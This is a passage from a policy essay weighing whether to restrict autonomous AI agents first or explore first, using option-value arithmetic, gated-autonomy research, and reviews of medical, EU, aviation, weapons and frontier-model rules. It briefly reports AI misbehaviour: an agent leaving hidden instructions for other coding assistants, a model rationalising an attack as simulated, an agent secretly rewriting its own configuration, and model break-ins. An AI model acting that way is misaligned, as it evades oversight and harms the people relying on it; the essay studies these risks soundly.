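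A real trial also lacks the isolation of a simulation, so it needs other limits, such as a small number of vehicles, a person who can take over, or a connection to only one network. These limits keep early mistakes small, but they also keep the agent away from some of the conditions it will meet later. For example, an attacker who finds a weakness in a network-defence agent during a trial at one small office has little reason to use it there, and can wait until the same agent guards a bank.

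## Choosing whether to restrict or explore first

Some evidence about an agent comes only from using it, but an agent is hard to restrict once it is widely used. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

People can still control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, an agent that defends one small office is easy to retrain. Once thousands of companies rely on it and have let their night-shift analysts go, switching it off leaves them all undefended.

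Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it, which depend little on better forecasts. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, and keeping alternatives available so that nobody depends on a single design. For agents, this favours limits on use over limits on training, because limits on training are harder to undo.

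In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) compared the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that its bluntest version is wrong. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still emits known pollutants, and regulators can limit those without understanding the engine. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a few competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection. Regulators struggled most when a technology did harm in a new way, as with the refrigerant gases that turned out to destroy the ozone layer, or when the harm depended on how people chose to use it. Parson lists artificial intelligence among the technologies so loosely defined that controls can easily target the wrong thing.

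The same distinction applies to autonomous agents. Engineers can restrict a robot early to keep it from knocking people over, because they understood how speed and mass cause harm long before anybody trained a robot. In AISI's tests, an agent left hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants, which few people would have thought to forbid in advance.

Restricting first and loosening later has precedents. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The feared disaster did not happen, though Parson accepts that this might have been luck.

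### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered development that permanently destroys a natural area, when the development's true costs may become clear only later. Leaving the area untouched has extra value, called quasi-option value, because people can still learn more before deciding. The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

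Suppose a company can either restrict an agent or release it without limits, and can't take back a release. Restricting the agent yields 60. Releasing it yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1, for an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10. If the company has to decide now, it should restrict the agent.

If it could first find out for certain whether the agent is harmful, it would release a harmless agent and restrict a harmful one. The expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. The quasi-option value is the difference between 96 and 60, or 36. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation. In slightly different notation, the value is

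E[max{S(θ), F(θ)}] − max{E[S(θ)], E[F(θ)]}

where θ is the unknown fact (here, whether the agent is harmful), S(θ) is the yield if the agent stays restricted, and F(θ) is the yield if it goes free. This is never negative, because picking the better option for each θ can't do worse on average than picking the same option every time.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the quasi-option value is positive, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*. If the chance of harm were 1% instead of 10%, releasing at once would yield 89 on average and waiting for certainty would yield 99.6, so a company that would lose more than 10.6 by waiting should release at once.

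This idea is usually cited in support of caution, but it only partly supports restricting first. The extra 36 comes from learning, so a company that restricts its agent and never investigates further gets only 60. If it also restricted the agent's training, it may have no unrestricted version to investigate.

### When a simulation is worth its cost

Real simulations don't give certainty. Suppose one costs 5, catches a harmful agent with probability d, and never raises a false alarm. The company restricts the agent if the simulation finds harm and releases it otherwise. The expected value is

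−5 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (60d − 1,000(1 − d)) = −15 + 106d

This is better than restricting immediately only if d is more than 75/106, or about 0.71. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value becomes −915 + 1,006d, and d must be more than about 0.97.

| Chance of catching harm (d) | Value if the loss is 1,000 | Value if the loss is 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | −412.0 |
| 0.7 | 59.2 | −210.8 |
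| 0.9 | 80.4 | −9.6 |
| 0.95 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
| 0.99 | 89.9 | 80.9 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

It helps to see where the threshold comes from. Let R be the yield of a restricted agent, G the yield of a harmless free one, L the loss from a harmful one, p the chance that the agent is harmful, and c the cost of the simulation. The largest share of harmful agents that the simulation can miss and still be worth running is

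((1 − p)(G − R) − c) / (p(R + L))

The numerator is what the company expects to gain from freedom after paying for the simulation. The denominator is what it would expect to lose if the simulation caught nothing. In the example, the acceptable share of misses is 31/106, or 29%. If the loss were ten times larger, the acceptable share would fall to about a tenth of that.

The choice also depends heavily on R, the restricted agent's performance. The humanoid robot that Zhang and colleagues trained with a safety filter kept 97% of its reward. If restricting yields 97 instead of 60, freedom is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 more, so even a perfect simulation isn't worth 5. If a restricted agent achieves nothing, a simulation that catches just 16% of harmful agents is better than restricting.

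Nobody has a reliable general figure for d. The Go program KataGo had a weakness to ring attacks, and d for that weakness was close to zero until somebody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

### What the calculation leaves out

If a simulation wrongly flags a share f of harmless agents as harmful, the value of using it falls by 36f, on top of its price. If it wrongly flags one in five harmless agents, d has to exceed 0.78 instead of 0.71. A simulation that flags every agent catches all the harmful ones but leaves the company with 55, which is the value of the restricted agent minus the price of the simulation.

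The 10% chance of harm is also a guess, and much of the dispute is probably about this number. If it were below 3.6%, releasing the agent without simulation would be better than restricting it. If a simulation catches 90% of harmful agents, simulating first is better than restricting as long as the chance of harm is below about 24%.

The model also adds up everybody's gains and losses as if one party bore them all. If the company pays for only a tenth of the damage, releasing at once is worth 80 to the company, so it will prefer releasing to restricting even though society as a whole can expect to lose. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for whole industries, that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the social damage. An average can also mislead when a single loss would destroy the company or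 much beyond it.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the company must choose between restricting the agent and exploring first. It could put a restricted agent to work while it simulates the unrestricted one. Suppose the agent will be useful for ten years and the yields arrive evenly. The restricted agent then earns 6 during a year of simulation, which the company would give up by keeping everything in the laboratory. This is a strong argument for restricting use while leaving training unrestricted, provided that the restricted agent is safe. The argument doesn't extend to limits on training unless the company trains two agents.

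### Arguments for restricting first

Barrington defends absolute prohibitions on a few terrible acts with an argument about probability. Suppose the chance that people would really want an agent to kill a large number of people is one in a million, and the chance that training has given it a faulty goal that favours doing so is one in a thousand. If the agent then proposes the act, it is about a thousand times more likely to be wrong than right. Designers lose almost nothing by forbidding the act, and they can do so without knowing what else the agent will learn.

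Designers who prohibit killing also have to decide how much risk is too much. If they forbade any chance of killing someone, an ambulance could never drive. If they forbade only acts that were certain to kill, the agent could take a 99% risk. Barrington would have the agent calculate the expected harm and round it to the nearest step, so that very small risks count as zero. The steps would have to get finer as risks add up, or the agent could replace one act that was certain to kill with a hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk and count as zero.

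Suppose a medical agent considers prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent when the patient recovers and punishes it heavily when the patient dies. Barrington would punish it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. Another option is to train a separate component, much like a safety filter, to veto such actions.

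The argument is convincing for acts that are almost never the best choice, but most of the disputed limits cover acts that sometimes are. A network defender, for example, should sometimes switch off a computer. The argument therefore justifies only a short list of prohibitions. An agent also has to recognise when it is about to break a rule. Mythos 5 convinced itself that the person it was attacking was simulated, and it could have used the same reasoning to get around a prohibition on harming people, so a veto outside the agent would be more reliable.

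Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a broader case. An open-ended system keeps producing new behaviour or solutions without a fixed goal. They define it by its effect on an observer. If the observer stops learning at time t, the system's later outputs become harder and harder to predict, so that for any later time t′ there is a still later time t* with

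E[L(Mₜ, A at t′)] < E[L(Mₜ, A at t*)]

where Mₜ is what the observer knows at time t, A is the system's output, and L is the error in predicting it. An observer who keeps watching can learn to predict better, which distinguishes an open-ended system from one that produces noise.

If a system really fits this definition, the explore-first side has a serious problem, because no amount of simulation can prepare people for everything the system will go on to produce. But limits written at time t also become outdated as the system produces new things, as Sheth and colleagues accept. They recommend continual checks, updated limits, and caps on how much the system's outputs can change from one to the next.

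Their evidence that this matters in practice comes mostly from reports about OpenClaw, a popular agent program. In one case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. They also argue that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once, though they support this with reasoning and examples, not an experiment. Their position is milder than the paper's title suggests, since they would allow plenty of freedom in art and games and are mainly worried about unconstrained deployment where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

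### Arguments for exploring first

Supporters of open-ended learning argue that some problems can't be solved by working directly toward a solution, because nobody knows what the intermediate steps look like. Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended learning has this benefit. One of their examples is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves small programs, which needed about a million attempts to find a useful new way of packing items into bins. An engineer who had allowed only sensible-looking programs might well have missed it. However, FunSearch could have this freedom because another program scored each attempt automatically and a bad packing method harms nobody. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for giving the same freedom to an agent that acts in the world.

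Limits written in ignorance can also forbid the wrong things. Parson describes how legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research with clumsy definitions, which scientists easily avoided as their methods advanced. A bad definition can also catch harmless work. Yet Parson concludes that governments need to be more willing to impose early controls, including on research, as long as they can tighten, loosen or redirect them when they learn more.

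Restriction can also do harm if it leaves a need unmet. The wargame planner that kept its aircraft at home had a perfect safety record but destroyed nothing. In energy policy, Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010, compared with about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but a country that avoids nuclear power out of caution and burns coal instead has probably not made itself safer. Designers who restrict an agent should likewise consider what will happen in its place. A tired human may drive instead, or a network may go undefended.

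Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators can learn about harms only from real-world use, they learn nothing by delaying, so it is generally better to adopt AI faster and discover the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

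Fisher and Hanemann had made a similar point about land in 1985. If only development can reveal what people need to know, the case for some development is stronger. But they asked whether development is the only way to find out, and how much of it is necessary. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, though a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it.

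Some discoveries require the real world, but not wide release. The evolved circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers needed only a single circuit board in a laboratory. Other discoveries, such as the attacks on KataGo, need only more computing. Learning by use is therefore a good reason to run small trials, but a poor reason to release an agent to everybody. The case for wider release is strongest when harms appear only at scale, such as the effect of a tutoring agent on a whole school system.

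*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a different argument against early restriction. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations change slowly. Since nobody knows which harms will occur, they prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over controlling who can develop powerful AI. For instance, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also worry that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced systems, everyone will depend on those companies.

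Resilience clearly helps, as when a human maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code in AISI's July incident. In the example, if society could reduce the damage from a harmful agent from 1,000 to 300, releasing the agent at once would be worth 60, the same as restricting it. But resilience works only for harms that people can survive, and it takes time to build. New models can outpace the people preparing for them, as AISI found with its Zero Energy range. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption also rests partly on rules that keep untested systems out of fields such as medicine, so their case against restriction depends to some extent on existing restrictions.

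### What rivals change

A company or an army that restricts its agents may lose to one that doesn't, and people often treat this as a reason to explore first. Collingridge, however, saw competition as an obstacle to good control. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought it reduced the number of options and dulled people's critical judgement, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology instead of looking for alternatives. On this view, competition explains why people fail to restrict a technology but doesn't justify the failure.

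A rival has two opposing effects on the example. Suppose it halves the value of a restricted agent, from 60 to 30. A simulation then has to catch only 44% of harmful agents to be better than restricting. But delay also loses more value when there is a rival. If simulating reduces the value by 30 instead of 5, the share it has to catch goes back up to 68%, almost where it started. Releasing the agent without limits or simulation is still worth −10, which is worse than restricting it.

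A company's recklessness still adds risk when its rival is reckless too. If two companies each release an agent with an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 19%. The argument from competition is much stronger when restricting an agent would lead to disaster, as it might for an army whose networks are under attack. In that case the value of restricting could fall below −10. Competition is also one reason some people want a legal ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), since a ban could bind every developer at once.

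### Starting narrow and widening with evidence

Designers can also begin with tight limits where failure would be serious and loosen them as evidence comes in. Several economic models support a similar approach. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a business. In its model, waiting keeps the business's options open but teaches it nothing specific to its own operations, immediate deployment commits it to today's technology, and a pilot costs a limited amount and lets it learn before making the larger decision.

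Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt a whole technology slowly at first and faster later. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest combining a tax with rules that keep the technology in low-risk sectors for a time, because it is easier to change course before many industries depend on it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know whether a firm learns about danger by expanding the technology or by waiting. They prove that a cap on the rate of expansion, adjusted over time, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee.

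In the example, a real trial at 1% of full scale might cost 5 to run, like the simulation, and a harmful agent would do damage of 10 instead of 1,000. If we ignore what the agent earns during the trial, the trial is worth −16 + 106d. It is better than the simulation if it raises the chance of catching harm by even one percentage point. But this assumes that an agent can do only a little harm in a small trial. An agent with open internet access may be able to do nearly all of its damage from a single computer, so designers have to limit its reach before they can rely on a small trial to limit the damage.

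Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, turned gradual widening into a precise method. Their agent has four levels of autonomy:

- level 0: a person does the task
- level 1: the agent asks for approval before each action
- level 2: the agent acts while a person watches and can take over
- level 3: the agent acts alone

A function κ(s, a) lists the levels of autonomy that the agent may use for action a in situation s. The agent uses each approval, refusal and takeover to learn how people are likely to respond, then picks the permitted level with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. It can't expand its own permissions, so if a level outside κ seems to have a lower expected cost, it has to ask a person before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

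They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a university campus. The robot could move freely where there were no obstacles, but at doors and crossings it started with only levels 0 and 1. The table shows how its behaviour changed when it repeated one delivery.

| Delivery | Person acts | Asks first | Person watches | Acts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
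| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot used the best level in almost every situation it could still encounter, though it still left some tasks to people. In a second test, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. At first, the car could use only levels 0 and 1 before pulling out, and only levels 0 and 2 once it was in the other lane, because stopping there to wait for permission would have been dangerous. The right restriction therefore depends on the situation, and asking for approval is not always the cautious choice.

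### Setting the starting limits

Designers face this choice again when they set the initial κ. If they allow only one level of autonomy in each situation, the agent has little to learn but may never reach the best arrangement. If they allow every level, the agent can reach the best arrangement, but it takes longer to find it and may act alone where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones where tests suggest the risk is low, such as on a motorway.

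They prove that the agent eventually settles on the best level if each situation keeps coming up, the person responds consistently, and the person is willing to approve every step on some route from the starting level to the best one. If the person never allows level 2 at a busy crossing, the robot never reaches level 3 there, even if level 3 would be safe. The wargame planner got stuck in a similar way when it had used up the failures it was allowed.

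Here "competence" means the level that works best given the person's responses. If people trust the robot too much, it will learn to act alone in situations it can't handle. Rare dangers are a particular problem because the proof depends on repetition. A person may approve hundreds of ordinary crossings before a child runs into the road.

Feedback also stops when the agent reaches level 3, since nobody is watching. In the car experiment, the agent learned to pass the obstacle entirely on its own and then received no further information from people. If the road changed, or an update changed the agent, nothing in this method would move it back to a lower level. Designers could permanently have a person watch one in twenty runs, chosen at random. That would reduce the savings from autonomy, but they would still find out when the limits had become too loose.

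## How laws and standards treat systems that learn

Most regulators restrict the release, use or later changes of a system that learns, and few restrict its training. This is similar to the NATO workshop's advice to limit market deployment specifically. A person who decides when a delivery robot may cross a road alone makes the same kind of decision on a smaller scale. The rules differ more in what evidence can lift a restriction than in which stage they restrict.

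| Rule or proposal | What it mainly restricts | What lifts the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US medical-device rule | Changes after release | Passing tests in a plan the regulator approved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Release and unplanned changes | An assessment of the system or the new version |
| European aviation guidance | Learning in flight | Nothing yet |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Formal development and fielding | Realistic tests and senior approval |
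| Red Cross proposal on weapons | Weapons with unpredictable effects | Showing that people can predict the effects |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | Secrecy about risks | Not applicable |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| UK call of November 2026 | Loss of human control | Nothing |

### Medical software that updates within a plan

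In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskier kinds of medical software before sale, and a major change normally needs another review. This is awkward for software that could improve with every hospital's data. The learning systems the FDA had cleared by 2019 were typically locked, meaning they stopped learning before they went on sale.

In December 2022 Congress allowed medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without another submission. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, assess their risks, and explain how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each update.

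The FDA first suggested the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. One of its examples was intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on new data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

Suppose the version on sale catches 95% of emergencies and gives six false alarms per bed per day. The plan allows updates that reduce false alarms, but the maker must first test each one on 1,000 recorded emergencies that played no part in training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches has to be at least 94%. The maker produces three updates:

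| Update | Emergencies caught | Lower end of interval | False alarms per bed per day | What the maker can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 960 | 94.8% | 4 | Release it |
| B | 945 | 93.1% | 2 | Keep it in the laboratory |
| C, which also warns 15 minutes ahead | 970 | 95.9% | 4 | Apply for a new review |

The plan blocks update B, though some hospitals might prefer it because staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond better to real ones. Update C passes the test, but early warnings are a new function, and the FDA has never considered what doctors would do with them. The discussion paper concludes that an update much like this one would need a new submission.

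The FDA approved the test for update A in advance but doesn't see the results before patients depend on the update, so their safety depends heavily on the test. A version that really catches just under 94% of emergencies would pass about one time in thirty. If the maker tested twenty such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 50%, so a careful plan would limit the number of attempts.

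The explore-first objection is that a plan can include only the changes somebody thought of. But the maker can still explore in the laboratory and submit whatever it finds, with some delay. That delay seems acceptable for an alarm in intensive care. On the whole, the procedure is closer to restricting first, since it limits each update before anybody knows what retraining will produce, but it does not restrict the retraining itself.

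### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The EU AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change in a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the first assessment.

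Article 15 adds a duty only for providers of systems that keep learning. They must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from how well new employees perform might start out underrating graduates of one college. It would then rarely recommend them, so it would get little data that could correct the error. The wargame planner that kept its aircraft at home had the same problem.

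The Act mostly does not cover research and testing done before a system is sold, except for tests in real-world conditions. A provider can therefore let a system learn freely in a simulator and then submit the trained system for assessment. The Act's restrictions apply mainly to the system's release rather than to how it learned.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object to assessments that treat AI systems as fixed. Many systems already adapt after release through memory features, and researchers are working on models that change their own weights. A plan for changes agreed in advance meets this objection only if it is specific. If a provider writes "the assistant will learn from its users", that covers almost every possible change. Providers also have to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which may catch a bad change, but only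 after it has reached someone.

These provisions have hardly been tested yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts. They also moved machinery to a part of the Act where sector-specific laws take precedence, according to LexBlog.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires that a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" never act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at any time.

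### Why airliners do not learn in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning after release. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, covers only models that engineers train on the ground and freeze before approval. Engineers can use data recorded in flight to train a new version, but that version needs approval before it flies.

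Regulators expect the worst failures on large airliners to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the clean-trials formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers rely on analysing a fixed design and testing its parts. If the design changes itself in flight, their analysis no longer describes the aircraft.

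One drawback of freezing a controller is that it cannot learn to fly a damaged aircraft. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight to compensate for simulated damage. Supporters of in-flight learning could argue that such a system might save an aircraft that a frozen one would lose. The strongest reply is that most flights involve no damage, so a learner that performs slightly worse on ordinary flights could kill more people than it saves. A filter with fixed limits might eventually allow some learning in flight. For now, EASA's guidance restricts learning in flight before it is known what a system can learn, and it does not specify what evidence would lift the restriction.

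### Testing and re-testing autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

"Formal development" and "fielding" both have narrow definitions. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design review. Fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A research team can therefore train an agent in a simulator for years, and explore what it can learn, before the first senior review.

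At the first review, officials check that testing plans exist and that the design is sound, including whether the weapon stops or asks an operator when it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. By the second review, engineers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive requires these tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which means looking for things the weapon might do that nobody designed. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it later behaves in unintended ways.

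When a system changes after its main operational tests, engineers have to check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature, and use modelling and simulation whenever feasible. They also have to look for new operating states. Suppose a defensive drone can patrol, track, fire or return to base. If an update adds a fifth state in which the drone follows a suspect vehicle, the Pentagon's testing director can order tests of how it behaves in that state. If the update changes how the drone moves between states, such as from tracking to firing, the whole system may need new operational tests.

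This works less well for a neural network. A retrained network could have the same four states and move between them by the same rules, but mistake a tractor for a tank. Testers who looked only for new states would miss the error. They may catch it under their general duty to check safety features, and a substantial change to the algorithms requires new senior approval if it goes beyond what officials approved before. But a weapon that learned continuously would change in small steps, none of them substantial, and the directive gives no rule for assessing their combined effect.

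Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". So a weapon that always stood down, like the wargame planner, would not pass merely because it had harmed nobody.

The directive also has large gaps. Officials can ask for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so it sets no requirements for the network defenders that participants in the NATO workshop disagreed about.

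Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported a more favourable view among advocates and experts, who found the new flowchart and working group helpful, partly because the revision added no major new limits on development. These assessments are compatible because a clear process helps the people building weapons but is still department policy, which the government can change without a vote in Congress.

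In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered such a change in a memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards, to keep up with AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 duties are still the ones to follow.

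The directive is closer to restricting first on use, but fairly permissive about learning in the laboratory. It requires "sufficient confidence", which is no more exact than the "sufficient" simulation proposed by those who favor exploring first.

### A ban on weapons nobody can predict

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict where, when and against what other autonomous weapons may be used. In its working paper for the August 2026 talks, ICRC (2026), it proposes limiting these other weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that in November the UN human rights chief, Volker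 Türk, called for a similar ban on unpredictable systems.

The ban on unpredictable weapons applies to a weapon only until people can predict its effects. A weapon that kept learning after launch would probably be banned, because the commander who launched it couldn't know how it would have changed by the time it fired. A weapon that learned freely in simulation but stopped learning before launch might be permitted under this rule.

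An artillery shell may land dozens of metres from its target, but gunners know how widely shells scatter, and that pattern stays the same from day to day. Nobody has a comparable table for a network that meets a kind of vehicle it has never seen. This difference weakens the objection that all weapons are unpredictable to some degree. The proposal's main difficulty is the word "sufficiently", which sets no error rate or method of testing. A treaty could leave these to technical annexes, but governments would have to agree on them.

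In a paper urging governments to act in 2026, the Red Cross also warns that the risks will be "far harder to contain" once armies have deployed these weapons widely. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and the Red Cross responds by calling for restrictions before that happens.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

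*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was cut back on the last day. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had countries "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

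The countries gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the countries will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. By the end of 2026, the talks had not restricted any weapon.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that two EU diplomats named Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel among the countries resisting binding rules. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant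 step forward", which is hard to accept given that the same countries had already been discussing the subject for more than ten years.

Armies are not keeping these weapons in simulators while experts prepare their reports, so waiting for the reports only resembles exploring first. The delay amounts to releasing the weapons without an international restriction, an approach that neither side at the NATO workshop proposed.

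### Transparency laws for the most capable models

General-purpose models are harder to regulate by use, because people keep finding new uses for them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates their developers instead. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and how they decide whether to release a model or use it widely in-house. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical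 safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

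Neither law sets a level of danger at which training or release must stop. A developer can train any system it chooses, find out what it can do, and then decide whether to sell it, provided that the developer publishes and follows its own rules. Both laws are therefore closer to allowing exploration first than any of the product rules are. The reporting deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to discover one of the break-ins by its models.

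An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully before they began to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought rules should be based on empirical evidence of what AI systems can do. His reasoning is close to the explore-first argument, although SB 1047 would have let developers train once the safeguards were in place.

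Supporters of transparency laws can reply that published frameworks and incident reports will produce the evidence Newsom asked for. But that evidence may come too late, because many of the incidents will already have happened.

The EU goes further on paper. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which general-purpose AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies risk assessment "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. Because this includes development, a bad enough result during training is supposed to stop the training. Scrutiny is meant to be proportionate to the risk, so the full procedure is not required for small models.

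The weakness is that the developer makes the judgement. The European Commission can check that judgement and, since August 2026, has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the Commission would need enough information and expertise to overrule a company about a model still in training.

### Whether developers limit their own training

Most frameworks that developers have written for themselves limit release and use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards had to achieve.

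OpenAI has since given both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating for hacking, and AISI wrote in December 2026 that its test results supported the rating. Both models are in public use. The risk delayed GPT-6 Astra's release, but OpenAI still trained a stronger successor within months.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) went further than most by committing the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, in February 2026, no longer committed it to pausing regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but any developer with competitors could make it at any time, and a commitment to pause restricts little if the developer can drop it when competition becomes serious.

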